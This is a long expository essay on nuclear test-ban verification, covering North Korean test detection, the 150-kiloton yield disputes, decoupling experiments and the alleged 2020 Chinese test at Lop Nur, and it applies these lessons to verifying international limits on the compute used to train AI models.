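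On 9 October 2006, 22 of the treaty network's seismic stations recorded an event of magnitude 4.1. North Korea, which had not signed the treaty, announced that it had carried out a nuclear test. American air samples collected two days after the explosion contained radioactive debris, and about two weeks after the test a treaty station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon. The formula for rock that transmits waves well gives a yield of about 0.45 kt, which agrees with the US government's estimate of less than a kiloton.

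North Korea's second test, on 25 May 2009, had a magnitude of 4.5, and 61 stations recorded it. Nobody reported any radioactive material. The US government concluded that North Korea had "probably" carried out a nuclear test, with a yield of a few kilotons. The same formula gives just over 1 kt. The two estimates differ considerably even though the explosion's location and magnitude were well known. The difference could reflect the depth of the device or the local rock.

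Seismologists easily recognised both events as explosions by comparing P and S waves at nearby stations, but the treaty organisation's routine screening came close to removing them from its list as earthquakes, because their surface waves were strong for their body-wave magnitudes. A working group recommended changing the rule, and the organisation adopted a new one in 2010. If the events had been removed from the list, governments would still have had access to the data, but an unannounced test might have attracted less attention.

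North Korea was also a fairly easy case. Earthquakes above magnitude 4 happen there only once every few years, mine blasts in the region are usually below 3.5, and China, Japan and South Korea all have their own dense seismic networks. The smallest test, in 2006, moved the ground about five times as much as an event at the network's threshold for Asia. The six detections therefore show that the system works for tests of roughly half a kiloton and above in a quiet, well-monitored region. They are weak evidence of how well it would detect a smaller test elsewhere by a state that wanted to keep it secret.

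### The 150-kiloton limit

Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, both sides tested openly at known sites, and explosions near the 150 kt limit were easy to detect and identify. But to judge whether the Soviet Union was complying, American seismologists had to estimate the yields of its tests from outside the country.

Yield estimates were described as accurate to within a "factor of two", meaning that the true yield had a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kt would usually produce an estimate between 75 and 300 kt. The range is lopsided because the errors are in the magnitude, which is measured on a logarithmic scale.

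Part of the uncertainty was a systematic error, or bias, caused by geology. The rock beneath the Nevada site is young, hot and perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The rock beneath eastern Kazakhstan is old, cold and solid. Americans had worked out the relation between magnitude and yield mainly from tests in Nevada, so applying it unchanged made Soviet tests look far too large. By the council's formula for Kazakhstan, a 150 kt explosion there has a magnitude of about 6.1, which its Nevada formula would convert to about 510 kt.

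American analysts subtracted a correction but disagreed about how large it should be. If the correction was too small by 0.1 of a magnitude unit, a 150 kt test appeared to be about 200 kt. Averaging readings from more stations would not remove this error, because it was systematic.

The treaty's drafters had anticipated the problem, and its protocol required each side to exchange geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions for each distinct testing area. But the protocol would take effect only when both countries ratified the treaty, which they had not done by 1988, although both considered themselves bound by the limit. The US Senate had held back partly because senators doubted that Americans could measure Soviet yields well enough, but the data that would have improved the measurements were available only after ratification. Even then, the protocol gave neither side a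 way to check the yields the other reported.

### The accusations

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation" of the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment examined the evidence the following year and found that, of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974, about 10 could have had estimated yields above 150 kt, depending on the estimation method. The same methods put about the same number of American tests above the limit.

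Measurement error alone would make about half of a country's tests at the limit appear to exceed it. The office calculated that, with a factor-of-two uncertainty, 20 tests at exactly 150 kt would have a 92% chance of producing at least one estimate of 225 kt or more. Statistical studies, including one at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that the whole series of Soviet tests was consistent with compliance.

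The office also criticised how the Defense Department had explained the uncertainty. The department's Robert Barker had told senators that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kt might, "with 95 percent probability", have been as large as 300 kt. The chance that a 300 kt explosion would produce an estimate of 150 kt or less was under 1 in 40, so a large violation was less likely to escape notice than his statement suggested. The office put the chance at about 1 in 1,600 for two such explosions and about 1 in 64,000 for three. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan pointed out at a hearing that a state that tested at 300 kt would also risk an estimate of 450 kt.

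The figure for a single test is sound, but the other two depend on the errors being independent. The office itself attributed most of the uncertainty about Soviet yields to the unknown bias, which would affect every test at the site in the same way. If American analysts had subtracted too much to correct for this bias, they would have underestimated the whole series, and repeated cheating would have been much safer than the 1 in 1,600 figure implies. The office's general point holds for random error, which a cheat cannot predict, but a cheat could exploit a bias in its favour, so the office recommended calibration.

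Officials also had to decide how far above 150 kt an estimate had to be before they treated it as evidence of a violation. The office compared an estimate of 160 kt to a radar reading of 58.7 miles per hour in a 55 zone. Police do not ticket a driver for that reading, because speedometers and radar are both slightly inaccurate. Using the same analogy, the office suggested that an estimate of about 180 to 190 kt would show that a violation had probably occurred.

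That line was too strict for the methods then in use. With a factor-of-two uncertainty and no bias, more than a quarter of tests at exactly 150 kt would produce an estimate above 185 kt. With an uncertainty of a factor of 1.3, which Americans achieved at their own test site, only about 6% would. The calculation that sets the smallest detectable loss of plutonium also applies here, with errors measured on a logarithmic scale. With a 5% false alarm rate and a 95% chance of detection, the smallest violation that analysts could detect from a single test would be a test of about 480 kt if the uncertainty were a factor of two, and about 230 kt if it were a factor of 1.3.

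Designers cannot predict a device's yield exactly, so the two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them.

Washington also came to demand greater accuracy. In 1974 officials considered a factor of two adequate, meaning a range with a 90% chance of containing the true yield, which is equivalent to a factor of about 2.5 at the later 95% level. By the late 1980s the administration wanted a factor of 1.3. Many people suspected that it had chosen this figure because a new American instrument could achieve it. The office argued that the standard should depend on how much harm a violation could do, not on the accuracy of a favoured instrument.

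### Measuring each other's explosions

CORRTEX measured yield at the other side's test site. Before the test, technicians drilled a second hole beside the one that held the device and lowered an electrical cable into it. The shock wave from the explosion crushed the cable from the bottom up, and equipment at the surface recorded how quickly it shortened. Analysts could calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. The administration proposed using CORRTEX for every test above 50 kt. Its drawbacks were that foreign staff had to be present each time and that it could not measure a secret test, because the cable had to be in place beside the device before the explosion.

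The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismology could estimate yields nearly as well as CORRTEX. American estimates still relied mainly on one type of wave. Combining two independent methods, each with an uncertainty of a factor of two, would reduce the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three would reduce it to about 1.5. Combining methods would not remove a bias that they shared. To correct that bias, the two countries needed to explode devices of known yield at the Soviet site, where CORRTEX could confirm the yields independently. The office estimated that after a few such explosions, seismologists working from a distance could match CORRTEX's factor of 1.3.

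Private scientists took the first steps. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations around the two countries' main test sites. The Soviets also set off chemical explosions of known size near their site so that scientists could study how the local rock transmitted waves. One station clearly recorded a 10-tonne blast from 255 km away, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand were arriving at the same time.

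In July 1987 Soviet negotiators proposed that each government measure the other's explosions with both CORRTEX and seismic methods. The two foreign ministers endorsed this in December, and in January 1988 teams visited each other's test sites to prepare. The Joint Verification Experiment consisted of one explosion in Nevada that August and another in Kazakhstan in September. At each site, visiting scientists measured the yield beside the device, and seismologists recorded the same explosion from a distance. Each side could then compare the seismic magnitude with a yield it had measured itself. The National Research Council later cited the experiment as evidence that a state can allow close monitoring at a test site and still protect its weapon secrets.

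The two governments then wrote on-site measurement into a new protocol to the 1974 treaty and signed it in June 1990. That September the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990), the result of more than two years' work, and the Senate approved ratification. The treaty came into force in December 1990, sixteen years after it was signed. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October.

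## Muffled explosions and the dispute over adequate verification

Under the 150-kiloton limit, neither superpower hid its tests, so the two governments argued about the size of the explosions. A ban on all tests is harder to verify, because a government that wanted to break it would try to keep the explosion from being noticed. Of the ways to do this, the one that has worried negotiators most since 1959 is decoupling, which means muffling a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

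### What the muffling tests measured

In a large cavity, most of an explosion's energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas inside, and the rock can spring back without breaking. The explosion still sends out seismic waves, but they resemble those of a smaller one. Seismologists call the reduction the decoupling factor. With a factor of 70, an explosion of 700 tonnes resembles one of 10 tonnes.

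In March 1959 a panel of American scientists reviewed ways a country might hide an underground test, and *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* told the president's science adviser that muffling looked the most promising. RAND's *Concealment of Underground Explosions* estimated that a cavity in salt would muffle a test by a factor of 300 compared with an ordinary explosion in the volcanic rock of Nevada. Experiments with chemical explosives had confirmed the principle, but the factor of 300 came from theory.

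The United States measured the effect with two nuclear explosions in a Mississippi salt formation. Salmon, in 1964, had a yield of 5.3 kt and left a cavity behind. Sterling, in 1966, had a yield of 0.38 kt and was set off inside that cavity. According to the National Research Council, the measured factor was about 72, so the 380-tonne explosion looked like one of roughly 5 tonnes. A computer calculation made shortly before the test had predicted a factor of 125. RAND's factor of 300 is not directly comparable, because RAND used a different rock as its baseline.

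Sterling's factor of about 70 was then often cited in arguments about cheating, usually without mentioning Sterling's yield. The council singled out the claim that a tester could make 70 kt look like 1 kt, calling it doubly false because nobody could fully muffle so large an explosion and the treaty's network would detect a 1 kt signal anyway. Experts generally agree that muffling is impractical above 10 kt.

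In the only larger test on record, the Soviet Union set off 8 to 10 kt in 1976 in a cavity too small to muffle it fully. Models adjusted to match Sterling predict that the cavity would weaken the signal by a factor of 50 to 65, but measurements at distant stations showed a factor of only 12 to 15. A government that had trusted the models would have expected a signal about four times weaker. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the test at magnitude 4.06, and news reports promptly described it as a decoupled nuclear explosion.

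Muffling also works less well on rapid vibrations. The council reproduced a calculation in which fully muffling a 10 kt explosion weakens slow waves by a factor of about 70, but waves at ten vibrations per second by a factor of only about 15. An early analysis of Sterling had cast doubt on the theory behind such calculations, because the explosion's signal seemed to fade at a quarter of the predicted frequency. *Sterling revisited* traced the mismatch to noise that the first analysts had not properly allowed for, and found near-perfect agreement with theory. The weaker muffling of rapid vibrations matters because stations close to a test, which have multiplied since the 1990s, can record them.

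The council's seismologists concluded that muffling a 1 to 10 kt test enough to cut its seismic signal by a factor of 50 to 100 was "not credible" for the countries that concerned the United States. Even if muffling cut the signal by a factor of 70, a 1 kt explosion would look like one of about 15 tonnes, which the treaty network could detect if it took place at Russia's Arctic test site. A secret tester would also have to hide the equipment, the work before and after the test, and any radioactive gas that escaped, and developing a new weapon usually takes a series of tests.

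This judgement covers several obstacles together, and nobody has turned it into a detection probability. It rests on one nearly fully decoupled explosion, one partially decoupled explosion and a handful of chemical experiments, because the United States never gave larger trials priority while it was still testing. The 15-tonne figure also applies to a closely watched site where the rock transmits seismic waves well. The council's confidence begins at 1 kt, so its judgement gives much less assurance about a muffled explosion of a few hundred tonnes.

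### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach people designing limits on AI, recounts the dispute. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the doubtful sites, which would also give them a chance to spy. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the talks failed to produce a full ban. The treaty they signed later that year prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

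No seismologist had calculated either number, three inspections a year or seven. Suppose there were 50 unexplained events a year and one of them was a test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would reach the right one 6% of the time with three visits and 14% with seven. Real inspectors would choose better, but science could not settle the argument, because someone still had to decide whether a 6% or 14% risk of exposure would deter Moscow and how much a missed test would matter.

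Decoupling made the decision harder because it increased, by an amount nobody could state precisely, the range of tests that might go undetected. Daley draws on political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. In Gallagher's account, opponents of a ban could make the assumptions about geology, construction and the containment of radioactive gas that most favoured a cheat, then treat any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying. Supporters could stress how hard it would be to hide a test and what would happen to a government that was caught. Both camps made technical claims, but those claims did not determine the standard of proof that either camp applied.

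The United States did not join a full test ban until it signed the present treaty in 1996, and the Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratifying it in 1999. *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, lists among the reasons doubts about verifying the ban in China and Russia and worries about the reliability of American warheads.

### Adequate for what?

American officials eventually settled on a standard that tolerates some undetected cheating. Verification is good enough if it reveals any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator its advantage. This resembles the IAEA's goal of timely detection of significant quantities, but the IAEA defined its terms in kilograms and months, while no agreed figures define "significant" or "in time" for nuclear tests.

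Without such a standard, nobody could verify the 1996 treaty. It bans every nuclear explosion, however small, and the United States reads this as forbidding any self-sustaining chain reaction. SWP puts the fission energy released in a permitted American experiment at the equivalent of about 0.1 milligrams of TNT. The monitoring network can identify explosions down to about 500 tonnes, so most of the prohibited range lies far below its limit. The practical question is whether a test too small to identify would matter.

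The National Research Council judged that low-yield or concealed tests would not let a state with little experience master weapons more advanced than those it could build without testing. Experienced states could gain more. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) summarises the council's findings that tests below 100 tonnes could help with warhead safety and simple low-yield designs, and that tests between 100 tonnes and 1 kt could help with better ones. China has carried out 45 acknowledged tests and the United States more than 1,000, so China would probably learn more from each new test.

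According to SWP's account of American plans, if the United States answered a violation by testing again, it would need six to ten months to prepare a basic explosion with few instruments and 24 to 36 months to prepare a fully instrumented one. Tests for a new type of weapon could take up to five years. Learning of a violation a few weeks sooner would therefore make little difference to a US return to testing, although it could matter a great deal for diplomacy or for collecting radioactive gas before it disperses.

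Gallagher concludes that adequacy is a political settlement. Instruments' detection limits and measurable false alarm rates narrow the plausible answers, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. The history of the 150-kiloton limit supports this, because Washington demanded more accuracy once a new instrument could provide it. The argument has a limit, however, because Sterling and the 1976 test did narrow the dispute by ruling out claims about 70 kt explosions that people could previously make.

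The Group of Scientific Experts, a body of government-appointed seismologists, narrowed the dispute further. It began meeting in Geneva in the mid-1970s, when no full test ban was in prospect, and spent two decades developing and trying out ideas for a worldwide monitoring system. Negotiators later built many of these ideas into the 1996 treaty. Daley takes the group as evidence that rival states can test verification together before they agree on what to verify, but admits that it is an imperfect model for AI because it was slow and could rely on existing arms control institutions.

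### The signal of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffling it to avoid detection. He also alleged that China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. The United States had never before directly accused China of violating the 1996 treaty, which both countries have signed and neither has ratified.

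Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, presented evidence from a station in Kazakhstan that had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). Yeaw placed the event at China's Lop Nur test site, about 720 km away, and saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests, as President Trump had promised the previous October.

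The test-ban organisation's account changed over the same eleven days. On 6 February its head, Robert Floyd, said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the date of the alleged test, and that closer analysis had not changed this finding. On 17 February he reported that there had been two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 universal time, and said that the data alone could not establish their cause. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds the change unexplained and suspects some communication with Washington. The statements don't contradict each other, since a signal too weak to classify is not "consistent with" a test. But anyone who read only the first would have thought that the network had recorded nothing relevant.

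Most independent seismologists have been cautious. NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that monitors for nuclear tests, found the same signal. The signal's P waves were strong compared with its S waves, as an explosion's tend to be. But the institute warned that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it, and that nobody could locate the event precisely. It could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Christopher Wright, an independent analyst interviewed in Stone's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (Science, 2026), thought a chemical explosion of a few tons could have caused the shaking.

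Estimates of the size vary with their assumptions. Osugi gives NORSAR's range as 3 to 15 tonnes, the State Department's figure is 10, and Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, mentioned "perhaps tens of tons" to Brumfiel. If 2.75 is a body-wave magnitude, the council's formula gives about 20 tonnes for rock like Kazakhstan's and 50 for rock like Nevada's. All these estimates assume that nobody muffled the explosion.

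SWP takes the allegation more seriously than the seismologists do. It multiplies the 10 tonnes by 20 to 40, a range for muffling in rock, to get 200 to 400 tonnes, and argues that an explosion that large was probably nuclear because permitted experiments are less powerful. This argument is circular, because the large yield follows only if China muffled the explosion, and the main reason to think it did is the belief that it was a hidden nuclear test. Without the multiplication, the yield is 10 tonnes, an ordinary amount of chemical explosive.

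SWP also interprets the second signal as the cavity collapsing. A cavity can collapse after an underground explosion, but two small earthquakes can also follow each other closely. The locations that Floyd published are about 60 km apart, whereas a test and the collapse of its cavity would happen in the same place. Single-station locations are too imprecise to rule out a collapse on that basis, or to show that either event happened at the test site. Osugi puts both locations well over 100 km from it. A collapse would also suggest that the explosion had damaged the surrounding rock, and muffling works best when the rock is undamaged. If the cavity did collapse, the true yield may therefore have been smaller than SWP's estimate.

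In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) reanalysed the network's recordings with a more sensitive method, which looks for signals that match the waveforms of earlier events in the same area. It can find events about ten times weaker than those found by routine processing. Over three days, in a region of roughly 580,000 square kilometres that includes Lop Nur, it found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty fell between 6:00 and 15:00, which Kitov takes as a hint that most were mining or other industrial blasts. The alleged test also falls in those hours, but a test crew might work in the daytime too.

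No analyst has reviewed these 30 events, and Kitov did not identify any of them as the test. They show that the region has about ten small events a day, so one faint signal from the general direction of a test site is weak evidence of a test unless something else distinguishes it from the others.

A larger earthquake near the site left better evidence of its source. In February 2022, stations recorded the magnitude 4.8 event, which moved the ground more than 100 times as far as the 2020 event. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, compared its waveforms at several stations with older records and found them more like those of past earthquakes in the region than those of China's past nuclear tests.

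Satellites have not helped much. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They point out that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site, and that a test in a tunnel might leave nothing visible from above.

### What could settle it

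China could release data from its own dense network of seismometers, which outsiders mostly can't use. "Seismologists in China surely have such data sets," Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Stone. Refusing would not prove guilt, but China has done little to dispel suspicion. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, notes that a 2020 State Department report complained that China was blocking the test-ban organisation's access to seismic data. According to SWP, China and Russia both declined an American invitation to visit the Nevada test site.

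The United States may also have more evidence than it has released. Its aircraft can collect radioactive gas, and its intelligence agencies may have intercepted conversations or photographed equipment. Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether any such evidence existed. Nobody has announced detecting radioactive material from the 2020 event.

The treaty encourages states to give notice of chemical explosions above 300 tonnes, which might prevent some suspicions. If the treaty were in force, the United States could also ask China for clarification and then request an on-site inspection. But the inspection would run into the same problem of location, because the two points Floyd published are too far apart for a circular search area of 1,000 square kilometres, the legal maximum, to cover both. Any short-lived traces would also have vanished long before the accusation, which came more than five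 years after the event.

The test-ban organisation can't carry out inspections until nine more of the 44 named states ratify the treaty, but it is practising for them. According to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), an interview with Floyd, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part in a mock inspection in Namibia in November 2026. Some played the inspectors and others the state under inspection.

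On 30 September 2026 the United States set off an underground chemical explosion with radioactive tracers at the Nevada site to improve its ability to detect decoupled, or muffled, tests. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) quotes the Energy Department's plan to check scientific models against the results and refine its detection algorithms. More data would help because few muffled explosions have been measured. But the experiment cannot show what happened in 2020, and chemical explosives reproduce only part of what a nuclear device does.

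*Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield* (2026) notes that chemical blasts and permitted plutonium experiments at former test sites have at times raised questions, and it proposes using neutrino detectors to show that an explosion was not nuclear. Nuclear fission releases an intense burst of neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything, so a suitable detector that recorded no burst could rule out a fission yield above some level. In principle, it could do this without revealing the design of the experiment.

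Rodgers and Bermudez suggest changing the rule as well as the monitoring. They would like the five main nuclear powers to agree on what counts as a nuclear test and to visit each other's sites. If the United States insists on testing, they would prefer an agreement that allowed very small, monitored tests, perhaps below 500 tonnes, to unrestrained secret testing. Negotiators made a similar compromise in 1963, when they left out the tests they could not agree how to check. The drawback is that states would be free to do any testing below the limit, including work on low-yield weapons.

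### Better monitoring as better spying

Daley mainly examines what happens when states try to verify limits on AI. Daley imagines a deliberately demanding agreement in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and allow it to be monitored. The agreement would give each side warning of what the other was doing without limiting what either could build. Daley assumes that both want this warning, and concedes that a country expecting a lasting advantage from being first would not.

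To check that a run stayed below the threshold, inspectors might ask for the number of chips, how they are connected, how busy they are, and details of the training. The same information could show how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, which sites do military work and how a leading company trains its models. Inspections posed a milder form of this problem in 1963. Daley cites work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain that arms control is rare because the openness needed to reassure a rival may also expose weaknesses for it to exploit.

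Daley thinks better monitoring technology may make agreement harder, even though satellites and remote sensors can replace some visits. The analytical tools that find a prohibited run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking reports. A series of summary reports might reveal how often a company starts new experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI. A government that fears this will release less, which leaves more doubt about compliance, and domestic critics can use the doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

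The argument is plausible, but the test-ban record supports only part of it. In 1963 Washington wanted inspectors on the ground because seismology was too weak, and better seismology would have reduced the need for them. In 1988 closer measurement at the test sites helped two hostile governments bring a stalled treaty into force. Both cases suggest that better monitoring makes agreement easier when the instrument reveals little besides compliance. A seismometer mostly records earthquakes, and the cable in the ground at Nevada measured little besides the yield. Logs from a data centre could reveal far more, so Daley's warning is stronger for AI than it would have been for seismology.

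Daley's main remedy is "filterability". The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley says it is a matter of conjecture whether this can be done for AI compute against a hostile state. Even if it can, it would not stop intelligence agencies from combining the reports with information from other sources.

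The essay also proposes that trusted experts test possible ways of cheating and publish how uncertain their results are, without publishing the methods. That might have helped in the dispute over decoupling, in which each camp could choose its own assumptions for decades. For AI, the experts would have to establish what size of undeclared training run a verification system could detect, with what probability and how soon. Detecting a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model gives no useful warning. Daley gives no numbers for size, probability or speed, and wants companies, chip makers and government agencies to start short, repeated trials, unofficially if necessary, before negotiators commit to positions.

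## How much AI compute matters, and how well it can be measured

Of the three figures Daley found missing (size, probability and speed), governments have come closest to supplying the size, through the compute thresholds already in several laws. A threshold partly serves the same purpose as the significant quantity for plutonium, because inspectors can use it to decide which amounts deserve their effort. But the IAEA could base the significant quantity on the amount of plutonium in a bomb, which changes little from year to year. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model, and the amount shrinks as training methods improve.

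### Where the lines are

The strictest detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI. Its thresholds and the main legal ones are:

| Operations | Source of the rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft | Run needs approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 | EU guidelines | Model normally counts as general-purpose |
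| 10^23 | MIRI draft | Ban on further training of an existing model |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft | Ban on the run |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of "systemic risk" |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Safety duties for the developer |

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* notes that a significant number of developers have passed that threshold, and that the Commission can also find systemic risk on other technical grounds. The threshold therefore prompts scrutiny but does not define the risk.

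The Commission based its threshold of 10^23 operations on existing models. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that this is roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on a large dataset. Officials compared eight reference models, which had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, reports that the Commission had proposed 10^22 a few months earlier. The tenfold change suggests that the Commission had little basis for choosing an exact figure.

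The 10^26 figure has a longer history in the United States. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists it in President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers to report training runs of that size, and in an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. Anthropic called it a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 the company has recommended 10^25 instead, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

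Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI give the fullest reasoning, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They set the ban at 10^24 because they expected models below that size to be safe with the methods of the time, and they wanted a buffer in case methods improved. Current practice already exceeded that limit, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had taken about 3 × 10^24. The monitoring threshold of 10^22 is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models of that size had so far seemed harmless. The agreement separately limits further training because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above 10^24 and released many of them for anyone to download. A treaty could not stop people from using those models, but it might stop them from making large changes to them.

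The draft compares its cap on operations with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Both limits are round numbers, so the parties avoid arguing over vaguer wording. But yield measures how destructive an explosion is, while the number of operations is only a proxy for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability itself, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They describe their own figures as guesses.

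Other treaty proposals range from 10^21 to 10^25. With the US figure included, the published thresholds differ by a factor of 100,000. By comparison, the dispute over whether 8 kg of plutonium was too high a figure concerned a factor of about eight.

### Counting the operations

The European Commission (2025) describes two ways of counting training compute in an annex to its guidelines. The hardware-based approach starts from the machines:

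operations = number of chips × running time × rated speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that chips achieve. The reference chip in MIRI's draft is Nvidia's H100, rated at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At full speed, sixteen H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second and reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in about a week. In practice chips run well below their rated speed. At 50% utilisation, the figure the draft uses to estimate the cost of runs, they would take about two weeks.

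The architecture-based approach estimates compute from the model and its training data. Training a typical language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. Two are used to predict the token and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model with a billion parameters therefore reaches 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. This method needs no information about chips, but the inspector has to know the model's size and the amount of data, which companies guard closely. Because the two methods draw on different records, an inspector with access to both sets could compare the two estimates, much as the IAEA compares an operator's measurements with its own.

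Both counts depend on what an "operation" is. Chips can do arithmetic faster with shorter, less precise numbers. On older chips, 8-bit arithmetic runs about twice as fast as 16-bit, and on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the ratio is about 4.4, so the same chip-hours can yield very different totals. MIRI's draft converts every run to 16-bit operations, also counts the operations in whatever format the developer used, and takes the higher figure, so developers can't lower their total by using shorter numbers.

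Different chips also need a common unit. The draft converts them to "H100-equivalents" using total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824. A chip that did half as many 16-bit operations per second would count as half an H100. This measure ignores memory and the speed of connections between chips, which also affect training. Scher and colleagues think these matter less than raw speed, but they include a memory limit in their definition of the clusters that a state must declare. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want companies that publish accounts of their total compute to publish the conversion ratios too, so that outsiders can interpret the reported chip-hours.

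Measuring a training run also requires deciding where it begins and ends. Developers often continue training an existing model, so a single model may result from several computations months apart. MIRI's definition covers nearly any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) and large searches for the best settings. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a developer's duties under EU rules if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it cannot know or estimate the original figure and the model is in the systemic-risk class, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations.

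### How much error is acceptable

The EU accepts a 30% error in compute estimates, according to Mondaq and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The PPC Land article adds that the margin applies to the reported estimate. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the systemic-risk threshold, may therefore have used anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 11.7 × 10^24.

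The EU margin would be far too loose for a plutonium plant, where the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1%, which still amounts to many bombs' worth of plutonium. It is more defensible for compute, because the thresholds are a factor of ten apart and nobody can say that 1.1 × 10^25 operations are more dangerous than 0.9 × 10^25. The margin is also close to the factor of 1.3 that Washington wanted for estimates of Soviet test yields. That factor came with a stated probability of 95%, but the EU margin, as both reports describe it, has no stated probability. The margin also doesn't measure how well an inspector could check a developer who was lying, because the developer makes the estimate from its own records.

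Outsiders estimate training compute much less accurately. Most developers keep the amount secret, and Scher and colleagues found confident estimates for only some of the models they charted. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the state of the art. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the amount.

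In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov considered why one such estimate might have been wrong. Nesov had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations, or about 50,000 H100s' worth. After the disclosure, Nesov guessed that Anthropic had used 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic, achieved a utilisation of perhaps 0.4 instead of 0.6 to 0.7, and trained a smaller model on fewer tokens. These changes halved the estimate to about 25,000 H100s' worth. The revised figures are also guesses, and Anthropic did not name the models below the line. But the example shows that a chip count alone is not enough to estimate training compute, because someone who knew exactly how many chips Anthropic had could still have been wrong about the arithmetic, the utilisation and the size of the model.

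### The quantity keeps moving

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. A standard estimate, based on models from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed falls about threefold each year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on a single scale to compare models that had never been evaluated on the same test. They estimated efficiency gains of about sixfold a year, which they consider higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

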